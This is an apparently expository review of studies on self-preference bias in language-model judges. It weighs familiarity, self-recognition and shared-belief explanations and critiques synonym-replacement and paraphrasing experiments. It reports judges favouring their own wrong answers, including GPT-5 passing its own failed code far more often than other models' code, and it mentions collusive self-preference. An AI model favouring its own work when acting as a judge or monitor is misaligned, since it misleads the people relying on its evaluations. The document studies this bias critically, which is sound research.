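They then divided the pairs by whether they included the judge's own answer. At the same difference in perplexity, win rates in the two groups were similar for every judge except Dolly and StableLM. Every judge also assigned lower perplexity, on average, to its own answers than to other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that the bias stems essentially from perplexity, with models favouring their own answers because those answers are familiar.

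However, they could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they observed the strongest self-preference and its proposed cause in different models. In an additional test, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also reacted to perplexity more than people did. But Chatbot Arena had no human votes on these models' answers, so the test could not show whether they favoured their own.

Even among the judges with both measurements, perplexity does not predict which ones favour their own answers. Four judges favoured predictable text more than people did, but only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B showed substantial self-preference. Oasst-pythia-12B, another of the four, also found its own text more predictable, so it should have favoured its own answers, but its bias score was slightly negative. Vicuna-7B had the same two tendencies and a score near zero. Noise in the bias score may have hidden a small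 effect in these two judges.

One of GPT-4's verdicts suggests an explanation other than familiarity. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 said that it could not see the objects around the user before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 gave a list straight away. People and GPT-3.5 preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues found that such disagreements often came from differences in style like this one, not from clear factual errors. They suggest that GPT-4 grades answers by the same policies it follows when writing. If so, a judge whose policy is to begin with a caveat would favour any answer that did so, even one in unfamiliar words.

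The similar win rates for own and other answers are also weaker evidence against self-recognition than they appear. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could barely recognise their own summaries without extra training, and the six open models here were probably no better. A judge that cannot recognise its own text will treat it like any other text, so these results don't rule out self-recognition in GPT-4. Alternatively, a judge might identify its own text by how predictable it is. It would then mistake another model's predictable answer for its own and favour both equally, so the win rates would be similar even though the judge was favouring text it took to be its own.

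### What else low perplexity may reflect

The sorting is observational, meaning that nobody made an answer more or less predictable to see whether the verdict changed. Predictable answers also differ from unpredictable ones in other ways, and may be more fluent or better. The comparison with human votes allows for this, at least to the extent that people also reward fluency and quality.

It does not account for shared belief. The judge in the leap-year example rates "61" as both improbable and wrong, while people who know the date would vote for it. That judge would appear to react too strongly to perplexity even if perplexity did not influence its verdict.

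Mistaken votes also flatten the human curve. If answer A is better in 80% of the pairs in a bin and people vote wrongly 10% of the time, they will pick A in only 74%. An accurate judge, which picks A in 80%, would then seem to overreact. This probably isn't the main explanation for the open models, since a 7-billion-parameter judge from 2023 is likely to make more mistakes than people do, which should flatten its own curve further. It could matter more for the stronger Llama models.

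To separate these explanations, an experiment must make a text more predictable without changing its claims, which judge paraphrasing tries to do. Chae and colleagues point out that familiarity also does not easily explain the author-label experiments, because changing the label changed the scores of identical selections.

### Earlier evidence from likelihood scores

Two papers from earlier in 2024 had already linked judges' scores to predictability, using texts that the judges had not written. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B on two tasks with human ratings. One task was to turn structured data into English sentences, and the other was to correct grammar. For each text they computed

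likelihood score = log P(text | input, task description)

unfairness score = judge's rating − human rating

after rescaling the ratings to the same mean and range. Their measure of bias is the rank correlation between the two scores, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that the judge overrates probable texts relative to people.

The correlation on the data task was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2, and on the grammar task it was 0.43 and 0.21. For both judges, the correlation on the data task was stronger for relevance and for coverage of the data than for fluency. Ohi and colleagues expected this because a fluent sentence should be fairly probable, whereas a sentence's probability has little to do with whether it includes all the facts it should. The result makes it harder to explain the bias as simply a preference for good writing.

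The larger figures are harder to interpret because GPT-3.5's token probabilities were unavailable, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's instead. GPT-3.5's bias towards text that was probable under Llama 2 was about twice as strong as Llama 2's own. GPT-3.5 may be the more biased judge, but the measure could also reflect how conventional a text is for language models in general. A preference for conventional text would not lead a judge to favour its own answers over those of similar models. The likelihood score, as defined, is also a sum over tokens and not an average, so longer texts tend to score lower whatever their wording.

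Ohi and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by changing the worked examples in the judge's prompt. They replaced eight random examples with eight on which the judge had been especially biased, each shown with its human rating. On the data task, Llama 2's correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.02, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 0.38 to 0.32. Both judges also agreed better with people afterwards. They may have learned from the examples to discount probability, or may just have learned the task. Ohi and colleagues suggest that likelihood might explain self-preference but leave that question to later work.

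Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, used SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. Experts had rated every summary on four qualities. The summaries predate GPT-4, so the judge could not favour its own. Stureborg and colleagues grouped the summaries by the rating they received and averaged the perplexity within each group. These are the averages for coherence:

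| Coherence rating | Average perplexity, rated by GPT-4 | Average perplexity, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

GPT-4's ratings follow perplexity much more closely than the experts' do. Here too the perplexity came from a different model, text-davinci-003, the closest available substitute. The table may also exaggerate the contrast if GPT-4 and the experts used the scale differently. When rating consistency with the article, the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5, while GPT-4 often gave low ratings. A judge that reserves its top rating for a few summaries will show larger gaps between groups, even if it ranks the summaries in the same order as the experts.

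GPT-4 also tended to give higher ratings to summaries of articles with lower perplexity. The articles had an average perplexity of 8.32 for summaries it rated 2 for coherence, and 6.51 for those it rated 5. For the experts' ratings, the averages were almost the same, at 7.67 and 7.63. Stureborg and colleagues take this as further evidence of bias. But a summary repeats the names and subject of its article, so an unpredictable article will usually have an unpredictable summary. GPT-4 may have been worse at judging summaries of unusual stories, or stricter about them, without reacting to the summaries' wording.

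### Self-preference among equally familiar answers

If familiarity is the whole explanation, a judge should show no self-preference when its own and other models' answers are equally predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with newer models. Its judges read a single answer and decide whether it meets a specific criterion, called a rubric, such as "no commas", rather than choosing between two answers.

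Pombal and colleagues use three benchmarks, two of which have rubrics that a program can check. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions about form, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with hidden tests. The program checks show which rubrics each answer fails, so the gold judgment involves no human votes. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has more subjective rubrics, and its gold judgment is a majority vote of five models.

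They look only at rubrics that an answer failed and count how often the judge wrongly passed it:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient towards its own failures and other models' failures. The denominator excludes models from the judge's own family. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests (38.0%) but on average only 1.9% of the failed tests of unrelated models, a ratio of 20.15. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 29.7% of its own failures and 16.6% of other models', a ratio of 1.78.

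Strong programmers tend to make subtle mistakes, so GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot regardless of who wrote them. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one capable model at a time, on tests that both had failed. The ratio remained between 5.5 and 12.3. But two programs can fail the same test because of different errors, and a model that overlooked a bug while writing is likely to overlook it again while judging. GPT-5 was also lenient towards the related model GPT-oss-120B, with a ratio of 11.91. Similar habits or blind spots explain this more easily than GPT-5 recognising its own work.

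Pombal and colleagues then tested familiarity and recognition on the nine judges with public weights. For familiarity, they sorted all twelve models' answers into four equal groups by the judge's perplexity and recomputed the ratio within each group. For recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each answer, and divided its own answers by its reply. In the following table, the second column is a simple average of the nine judges' separate ratios, for comparison:

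| Benchmark | Average ratio | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own answers it claimed | Own answers it did not claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On LiveCodeBench, judges still passed their own failed answers more readily than other highly predictable answers, though the size of the effect is uncertain (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). The ratio on HealthBench was 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06), but these judges had almost no average self-preference there to begin with. On IFEval the ratio fell to 0.94, with an interval that includes 1, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. Pombal and colleagues emphasise the two ratios above 1, which count against familiarity as a complete explanation, but the IFEval result leaves it possible that familiarity explains much of the effect on some tasks.

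The most predictable quarter of answers is also a wide group. A judge's own answers may still be the most predictable within it, so some of the 1.48 could come from those remaining differences in perplexity. The other three quarters help little because judges' own answers rarely fall into them. In the third quarter on LiveCodeBench, for example, the ratio was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44. Low perplexity and the judge's own authorship are so closely linked that sorting existing answers by perplexity can hardly separate their effects.

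The results for recognition look clearer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge claimed as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. Pombal and colleagues read this as support for the link between self-recognition and self-preference. The 0.72 is harder to explain, because a judge that was neutral until it recognised an answer should have a ratio near 1 for unclaimed answers. Instead, judges were stricter with their own unclaimed failures than with other models' failures.

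One reason might be that judges claim the answers they think are good, as Davidson and colleagues found with security questions. A judge that misses a bug would then be more likely to pass the program and to claim it, so the split would appear even if claiming authorship had no effect on the verdict. The two columns may also contain different mixtures of judges, since a judge that claims nearly everything contributes little to the last column. Dividing other models' answers in the same way would help. If judges were equally lenient towards failures they wrongly claimed, the leniency would depend on the claim, or whatever prompts it, rather than on actual authorship.

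The split between claimed and unclaimed answers gives less support to the recognition explanation on the other two benchmarks. Judges showed no self-preference on HealthBench even for answers they claimed, and on IFEval the intervals for claimed and unclaimed answers overlap. The perplexity and recognition tests needed access to a model's internals or extra prompting, so they left out GPT-5, which had by far the largest ratio on LiveCodeBench. The earlier study likewise did not test the cause of self-preference in GPT-4, its most striking case.

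### A preference for English that perplexity does not explain

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether perplexity explains why judges often prefer answers in English to answers in other languages. English might simply be more predictable to them. The study does not involve judges' own answers, but it is relevant because Wataoka and colleagues explain self-preference as a by-product of perplexity.

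Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer, each in either English or the language being tested, and was told to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct.

A short answer from a dataset may have high perplexity merely because the model would have phrased it differently. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked the judge the question without showing it any options, had GPT-4.1 insert each option into a reply in the judge's own style, and computed perplexity only over the words that carried the answer. For the leap-year question, the judge would read "To find the day number, let us add up the months", but only "day 61" would count. The resulting perplexity reflects the content and language of an answer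 much more than its style, so it is a poor measure of how familiar the phrasing is.

Judges tended to prefer the more predictable answer, as expected, but the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9 to 16% of the variation in preference. With the difference in perplexity held fixed, the multilingual judge M-Prometheus-14B was still more inclined to pick an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both answers were in English.

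Zhou and colleagues tested how much language helps predict preference beyond perplexity by fitting two regressions, one with perplexity alone and one with both perplexity and language. Adding language improved the prediction most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. Tokenisers often split text in languages with little training data into more and smaller pieces, which makes perplexity per token hard to compare with English. This may explain part of the Yoruba result.

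Errors in measuring perplexity would also exaggerate the role of language. Zhou and colleagues could not check GPT-4.1's rewritten replies by hand and note that some differences in phrasing may remain. Random error in a predictor weakens its correlation with the outcome, and a second predictor that is known exactly, such as language, then absorbs part of its effect. Studies of self-preference that control for perplexity have the same problem. If perplexity is a noisy measure of how familiar a text is to the judge, an effect that remains after the control may still be partly due to familiarity.

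## Small edits to the judge's own answer

Sorting existing answers by perplexity cannot show what a judge would do if only an answer's wording changed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that hiding the authors' names removed only about 8% of the bias among judges of medical answers. If judges respond to authorship at all, they must infer most of it from the text. Researchers have therefore rewritten the answers and had the judges evaluate them again.

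### What rewriting can show

The aim is to change how an answer is worded while keeping what it claims. If the judge's preference changes, wording was part of the cause. If it stays the same, the judge is probably responding to the content. Researchers have used four designs:

| Design | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the judge's own answer | Its wording | Its conclusion and quality, and the whole rival answer |
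| Have the judge paraphrase the rival answer | The rival answer's wording | Both conclusions, and the judge's own answer |
| Rewrite both answers into a common style | Both wordings | Both conclusions, and the gap in quality |
| Swap the reasons | Which model argues for which conclusion | The two conclusions |

Rewording the judge's own answer makes it harder for the judge to recognise and less predictable to it, so a change in preference alone does not show whether recognition or familiarity was responsible. A rewrite can also change more than it should.

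An edit may make the answer worse. A synonym that almost fits leaves a clumsy sentence, and a judge would be right to lower the score for it, but the result will look like reduced self-preference.

An edit may also change what the answer claims. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), GPT-4.1 paraphrased 400 answers with as little overlap in wording as possible. The researchers checked 40 by hand, and 39 had kept their meaning. GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of the full 400 as possibly invalid. The one failure in the hand check was a reply to a question with a unique correct answer, the kind used in experiments that rely on an answer key. An error rate of about 2% is low, but some of the effects described below are only about 3 points.

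A model that paraphrases an answer may leave traces of its own style. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's activations to tell machine text from human text. The method was less accurate when a model had paraphrased both kinds of text than when only the machine text was paraphrased. This suggests that machine paraphrase makes human writing look machine-written. A judge might therefore be responding to the paraphrasing model's style rather than to the loss of its own style.

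Editing only one of the two answers creates a further difference between them, since only one has passed through an editor. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem in reward models, which are models trained to score answers. They asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, and found that it nearly always corrected typos as well. When they reversed the sentiment of a set of texts and then reversed it back, the reward model's scores did not return to their original distribution. They therefore compare the rewrite with a second rewrite that restores the attribute, instead of with the original. For a text that had the attribute to begin with,

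effect = score(text rewritten twice) − score(text rewritten once)

Both versions now have their typos corrected, so the side effect of correcting them cancels out. This works only if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the attribute. For self-preference, an equivalent test would compare two edited versions of the judge's answer, only one of which still sounded like the judge. Editing both answers in the same way would be simpler, but Mahbub and Feng list this as unexplored.

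Judges may also react to particular words for reasons unrelated to authorship. In one case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), Claude-Haiku judged whether an AI agent's behaviour was safe under a written policy. It returned "unsafe" when the policy used the words "must not" and "safe" when the policy used "is prohibited from". *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for judges, treats this instability as a general fault and uses paraphrased answers to look for it. A verdict that changes after an edit is therefore evidence about authorship only if verdicts change more often when the judge wrote the edited answer.

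### The reading-comprehension test

Mahbub and Feng made very small edits to models' answers to questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Its passages are stories and magazine articles averaging about 4,200 words, and each question has four options. Mahbub and Feng used the 2,086 questions in the validation set. Five models wrote the answers: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. The same five models were the main judges. A judge received the passage, the question and two answers, and replied "1" or "2" to indicate which was correct.

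Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer. They had the judge compare the answers in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed. The answer key shows whether each remaining verdict is correct, so nobody has to estimate quality. In the harmful cases, where the judge's own answer is wrong, its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the rival answer, so 30% accuracy means 70% harmful self-preference.

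The filtering drops verdicts on which a judge contradicted itself. Weaker judges did this more often, so each judge's results come from a somewhat different set of pairs. An edit could also change which verdicts are consistent enough to count, so accuracy before and after the edit might be measured on slightly different pairs.

Before any editing, DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its pairs, but that answer was right in only 66% of them. The weaker models chose their own answers less often than they should have. DeepSeek-V3 was a more accurate judge than Llama-4-Scout overall, but less accurate than either Llama 4 model when the judge's own answer was wrong. Some of this lower accuracy may come from question difficulty rather than self-preference, since the questions a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard. Roytburg and colleagues later tested this objection with the same dataset.

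In a separate prompt, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Across about 6,700 harmful cases, the correlation between claiming an answer and preferring it was 0.63. If judges claimed their own answer half the time and preferred it half the time, this correlation would mean they chose the same answer in both prompts for about 82% of pairs.

Mahbub and Feng took this to confirm that self-preference and self-recognition are linked. But as in the summary experiments, the judges may simply have named the answer they thought was better both times. This is especially likely in the harmful cases, because the judge has already picked the wrong option and may still believe it is right.

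### Replacing two words

To make the judge's answer harder to recognise, Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in its reason with synonyms and left the chosen option unchanged. Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, selected the words and their replacements. It was supposed to avoid words that appear in the question and very common words such as "the".

Feng, in *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, shows a real pair of answers that can serve as an example. The question is how a ship in a science-fiction story navigated an alien cosmos. One model answered that the crew calculated the route, and its reason ended:

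- Before: "as evidenced by Bayne's astrogation and the crew's efforts to plot a course"
- After: "as shown by Bayne's astrogation and the crew's attempts to plot a course"

The second version is an invented example of the kind of edit the experiment uses. The other model answered that the crew sighted alien stars, "which corresponds to option B". Mahbub and Feng's prompt for writing answers includes a sample reason that ends with the same phrase. Some of what looks like a model's own style may therefore reflect how closely it copies the prompt.

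The idea for the edits came from detectors of machine-written text that change a few words and measure how much less probable the text becomes under a particular model. A large drop suggests that this model wrote the text, because a model tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability. If a judge recognises its own writing in a similar way, a few substitutions could remove the signal it relies on.

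But those substitutions also make the answer less familiar. Suppose a reason has 30 tokens, and an edit replaces two tokens of probability 0.5 with two of probability 0.05. If the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises by about 17%. A judge that favours predictable text would then favour its own answer less, even if it had never recognised the answer as its own. Synonym replacement can therefore show that self-preference depends on exact wording, but not whether the judge uses that wording to identify the author.

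The edits reduced self-recognition in the harmful cases, particularly for the stronger of the five main judges, and increased their accuracy. Mahbub and Feng then tested four additional judges against the original five models:

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong, before | After | Self-recognition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.78% | 33.52% | 8.28% | 7.11% |
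| Kimi-K2 | 28.84% | 32.18% | 66.99% | 65.89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.28% | 31.43% | 76.23% | 72.94% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.56% | 63.94% | 46.17% | 42.84% |

All four became more accurate in the harmful cases, but three of them still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

The edits can also do damage when the judge's own answer is right. Mahbub and Feng applied them to those pairs too and calculated the change in overall accuracy, apparently in percentage points:

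| Judge | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.35 |
| Kimi-K2 | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.49 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.05 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.26 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.80 |

Six of the nine judges improved, and Mahbub and Feng conclude from this that synonym replacement is stable and preserves justified self-preference. That seems too generous, because Mistral-Small's overall accuracy fell slightly even though it gained 6.74 points in the harmful cases. If the harmful cases made up half of its pairs, it must have lost about 7 points in the other half. The edits would then have made it less likely to choose its own answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

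A general shift of this kind hurts strong models most. DeepSeek-V3's own answer was right in about two-thirds of its pairs, so shifting its choices away from its own answers spoils more verdicts than it corrects. A uniform shift of about 9 points would be enough to produce its loss of 2.80. Mahbub and Feng use DeepSeek-V3 as their main illustration of harmful self-preference, but the remedy made it a worse judge overall.

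### Did the edits make the answers worse?

A general shift away from the edited answer is also what one would expect if the edits had lowered its quality. To check this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same pairs, with and without the edits, to third-party judges, which had written neither answer. If the edits had damaged the answers, these judges should have turned against them too. The comparison is

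own-answer effect = change in preference when the judge wrote the edited answer − change in preference when it wrote neither answer

Every judge reacted much more strongly to edits of its own answers than to edits of other models' answers. Mahbub and Feng conclude that reduced self-recognition was the main cause of the change and that lower quality had at most a small effect.

This is the strongest control in the experiment, but it assumes that the same loss of quality would affect every judge equally. An undecided judge is easier to sway. In the Bradley–Terry model, lowering an answer's quality by 0.2 reduces the chance of choosing it from 50% to 45% if the judge was undecided, but only from 95% to 94% if it was nearly certain. Roytburg and colleagues argue that judges may be particularly uncertain about questions they answered wrongly themselves. A third-party judge that could answer the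 question correctly would be less likely to change its verdict because two words were replaced with synonyms.

The comparison also cannot rule out familiarity as an explanation. The detectors that inspired the experiment work because small edits lower the probability a model assigns to its own text more than the probability it assigns to other text. A judge that favours predictable text would therefore also react more to edits of its own answers.

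Mahbub and Feng also use the comparison with third-party judges to assess other ways of hiding authorship. They tried replacing four words, adding spelling errors, and using Tarot, an existing tool for disguising who wrote a text. For each method, they divided the change in judges' preference for their own answers by the change in third-party judges' preference for those answers. They argue that a higher ratio is better because the method affects self-preference while doing little other damage. But the ratio can be high even when the effect is small. An edit that moved self-evaluations by 2 points and third-party evaluations by 0.1 would have a ratio of 20 but correct very few verdicts.

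Mahbub and Feng also checked quality with OpenAI's o3 model, as a stand-in for human judgment, and then with people. They hired 30 annotators to compare the original and edited versions of 500 answers from five models. Five annotators assessed each pair, giving 2,500 judgments. They saw the versions in random order, without knowing which was which. A binomial test, which checks whether a split could plausibly come from tossing a fair coin, showed no difference in quality, and Mahbub and Feng describe the two versions as equivalent.

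Finding no difference is weaker than showing equivalence, because a study can miss a difference too small for its sample. If all 2,500 judgments were independent, the study would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a 53% to 47% preference for the originals. But people who assess the same pair are likely to agree with each other, so the judgments contain less information than 2,500 independent ones would. If the five people assessing each pair always agreed, the study would in effect have had only 500 judgments, and the preference would have had to be about 56% to 44% for the same chance of detection.

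A quality difference too small for the human study to detect could still have contributed to the judges' gains in accuracy. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 53% to 47% preference for the original answer corresponds to a quality loss of 0.12, which would reduce an undecided judge's chance of choosing the edited answer from 50% to 47%. Three of the four additional judges gained only a little over 3 points of accuracy. A loss of this size is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because many of their verdicts were probably less evenly balanced.

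To show equivalence, researchers would choose the largest difference they consider negligible and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin in either direction. Failing that, they can report how large an effect their study would have detected. Żatuchin does this for his null result, reporting that his combined data had a 97% chance of detecting an own-model effect of 5 points.

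Human annotators might also see no difference between "efforts" and "attempts" while a model treats them differently, as Claude-Haiku did with two phrasings of the same prohibition. The third-party comparison addresses this only if the judges are sensitive to the same differences in wording.

### Restyled code

A computer can check whether an edit to a program has changed its content. Mahbub and Feng took solutions to MBPP+, a set of Python problems, from Chen, Wei and colleagues' data. The judges were Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B. In every pair, the judge's own solution was wrong and the rival's was correct.

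Qwen3-Coder-480B rewrote the judge's solution in a different style, for example by replacing step-by-step instructions with a declarative expression. It had to leave the comments and the logic alone. Mahbub and Feng ran both versions on the test cases given in the question and discarded the 2% whose outputs differed. These are the results before and after restyling, in per cent:

| Rival model | Llama-3.1-70B accuracy | Llama-3.1-70B self-recognition | Llama-3.3-70B accuracy | Llama-3.3-70B self-recognition |
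|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 18.2 → 18.2 | 68.2 → 68.2 | 14.3 → 35.7 | 35.7 → 30.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.7 → 35.3 | 42.9 → 32.4 | 22.7 → 54.5 | 13.6 → 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 → 37.2 | 25.6 → 17.1 | 39.0 → 50.0 | 6.9 → 3.6 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 33.3 → 42.9 | 46.7 → 42.9 | 66.7 → 83.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.2 → 22.2 | 33.3 → 55.6 | 37.5 → 50.0 | 12.5 → 12.5 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 14.3 → 22.2 | 39.3 → 25.9 | 13.3 → 13.3 | 33.3 → 20.0 |

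Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve pairings and stayed the same in four. The gains were mostly larger for Llama-3.3-70B. Some of the gains are probably based on very few problems. For example, the rise from 66.7% to 83.3% against Llama-3.2 1B would match a change from four to five correct verdicts out of six.

Mahbub and Feng describe the overall trend as less self-recognition and better judging, but larger drops in self-recognition did not come with larger gains in accuracy. The largest gain in accuracy, 31.8 points for Llama-3.3-70B against GPT-3.5 Turbo, came with a slight rise in self-recognition. Against Phi-3.5 Mini, the same judge's self-recognition fell by 13.3 points and its accuracy did not change. The correlation between the two changes across all twelve pairings is very close to zero. With groups this small, noise could easily hide a real relation, but the table does not support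 the claim that accuracy improved because recognition fell.

Restyling may also have helped the judges by making bugs easier to see. A bug that is easy to overlook in a long loop may stand out in a single expression, or the reverse. A third-party judge could show whether the restyled programs were easier to find fault with, but Mahbub and Feng report that comparison only for the reading-comprehension answers. The test cases in the question also only partly check whether two programs are equivalent, since the programs can agree on those cases and differ on other inputs.

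### How much of the effect recognition can explain

Self-recognition in the four additional QuALITY judges fell by 1.1 to 3.3 points, while their accuracy in the harmful cases rose by 3.2 to 6.7 points. Mistral-Small had the largest gain in accuracy and one of the smallest drops in recognition. These results are also hard to explain if judges simply prefer whichever answer they would claim as their own, because recognition and accuracy should then change by about the same amount.

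The comparison is not exact, because the recognition figures for these judges cover all pairs and the accuracy figures cover only the harmful ones, where recognition may have fallen further. After an edit, a judge might also give the same reply about authorship but with less confidence. A model may also respond to its own text in ways that its explicit statements about authorship do not reveal, as *From Simulation to Enaction* found.

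Some judges often prefer their own answers without identifying them as their own, which is harder to explain. Mistral-Small identified its own answer only 8.3% of the time, far less than the 50% expected from guessing, yet it chose its own wrong answer in 73% of the harmful cases. In the code test, Llama-3.3-70B identified its own solution in 6.9% of its pairs with GPT-4o and preferred it in 61%. These judges therefore often preferred an answer that they attributed to the other model, unless many of the failures to identify an answer were replies that changed with the order of the answers. Such choices could result from familiar wording or shared belief, but not from the judge explicitly deciding that it wrote the answer.

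## Rewriting the rival answer in the judge's own style

Replacing two words makes the judge's answer look slightly less like its own work. Mahbub and Feng then did the opposite and made the rival answer look more like the judge's. They asked each judge to rewrite the rival answer in its own words while keeping the meaning, and they left the judge's answer unchanged. They call this judge paraphrasing. In the harmful cases, each judge was therefore rewriting a correct answer to a question it had answered wrongly.

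In the leap-year example, the judge added up the months in full sentences and arrived at day 60. The other model's terse "Day 61. That's 31 + 29, plus one" might become "To find the day number, let us add up the months. January has 31 days and February has 29, so 1 March is day 61." The two answers now sound alike and differ only in how many days they give February, and therefore in the day number.

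### What each explanation predicts

If the paraphrase works as intended, it removes nearly all the difference in wording and none of the difference in content. The possible causes of self-preference then lead to different expectations:

| Cause of the preference | Self-recognition after the paraphrase | Harmful self-preference after the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| The judge favours familiar wording | No clear prediction | Shrinks |
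| The judge recognises its own wording | Falls towards guessing (50%) | Shrinks |
| The judge recognises its own conclusion | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |
| The judge agrees with the conclusion | Stays about the same, if the judge claims whatever it agrees with | Stays about the same |

If these causes act together, the bias should shrink but not disappear. Mahbub and Feng expected the paraphrase to reduce self-preference more than synonym replacement had.

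### The result

After the paraphrase, judges picked out their own answers more often, and they also chose their own answer more often when it was wrong. Mahbub and Feng show these increases in bar charts but give no numbers for them in the text or tables, so their size is harder to assess than the effect of the synonyms.

Mahbub and Feng also describe this result in different ways. In the abstract published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, they write that self-preference "recovers", which could just mean that it returned to its original level. In a NeurIPS abstract, they write that paraphrasing "can reverse the effect". They make their strongest claim in the body of the paper, where they write that the paraphrase makes harmful self-preference worse. Shared belief predicts a return to the original level, but an increase needs a further explanation.

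Mahbub and Feng conclude that self-preference has more than one source. They think that once both answers sound the same, the judge chooses the one it agrees with.

This is plausible because the judge is prompted to choose the correct answer, not the better-written one. On a multiple-choice question, a judge that picks the option it believes is correct is following its instructions. Shared belief would probably have less influence on judgments of poems or product descriptions, which have no single conclusion to agree with, so a paraphrase might work better there.

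The increase in self-recognition is hard to interpret as evidence that judges recognize their own writing, because after the paraphrase the judge has produced the wording of both texts. The scoring still counts only the original answer as the judge's own, and the conclusion is the main remaining clue to which answer that is. A judge that works out the question again as it reads will often reach the same wrong option and can pick the answer that states it. It can do this without any self-knowledge, although *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, describes what survives the paraphrase as "semantic self-knowledge", meaning knowledge or preferences unique to one model.

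### Did the paraphrase damage the correct answer?

A judge would also choose its own answer more often if the rewriting had made the rival's answer worse. Two of the five judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are small models, and a small model that rewrites a stronger model's explanation may lose the detail that made it convincing. A judge that believes the rival's answer is wrong may also rewrite it in more hesitant language. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* found that GPT-4.1's paraphrases almost always kept their meaning, but that is little evidence about how well these two judges paraphrase.

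Style and content are also hard to separate in an explanation. In the example from Feng's slides, one model supports its option with evidence from the story, while the other's only reason is that the text mentions the crew sighting alien stars. If the first model rewrote the second one's reason, it could cite evidence, which would add content, or cite none, which would leave a difference that readers might notice. The paper's appendix includes the prompts for writing answers, judging them, choosing synonyms and restyling code, but not the prompt for paraphrasing, so it is unclear whether the judge was given the passage when it rewrote the answer.

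The answer key would not reveal such damage, because Mahbub and Feng mark an answer by the option it selects. A rival answer would still count as correct even if its rewritten explanation no longer supported that option. They also acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness, tone or length, and a full rewrite can change any of these more than replacing two words with synonyms can.

For synonym replacement, they had third-party judges, the o3 model and human annotators check whether the edits had lowered quality. They report no such checks for judge paraphrasing. This is a serious gap, because rewriting the whole explanation is much more likely to change its quality than replacing words with synonyms.

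Besides detecting damage in general, third-party judges could test whether agreement takes over once the wording is equal. If it does, a third model that answered the question correctly itself should choose the correct answer more often after the paraphrase, because it agrees with that answer. If the paraphrase weakened the correct answer, the same model should choose it less often. Mahbub and Feng already have the models and questions for this test and would only need to show the rewritten pairs to the other judges.

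### Why the bias might rise

Even if the paraphrase did no damage, shared belief does not by itself explain an increase. Suppose the judge's average leaning towards its own answer is the sum of two parts:

leaning = c + w

Here c is the advantage the judge's own answer gets from its conclusion, and w is the advantage it gets from its wording. The paraphrase gives both answers the same wording, which leaves only c. If the judge favors its own wording, w is positive and its preference for its own answer should fall. That preference could rise only if w was negative, meaning the judge already preferred the rival's wording, or if the paraphrase changed something else.

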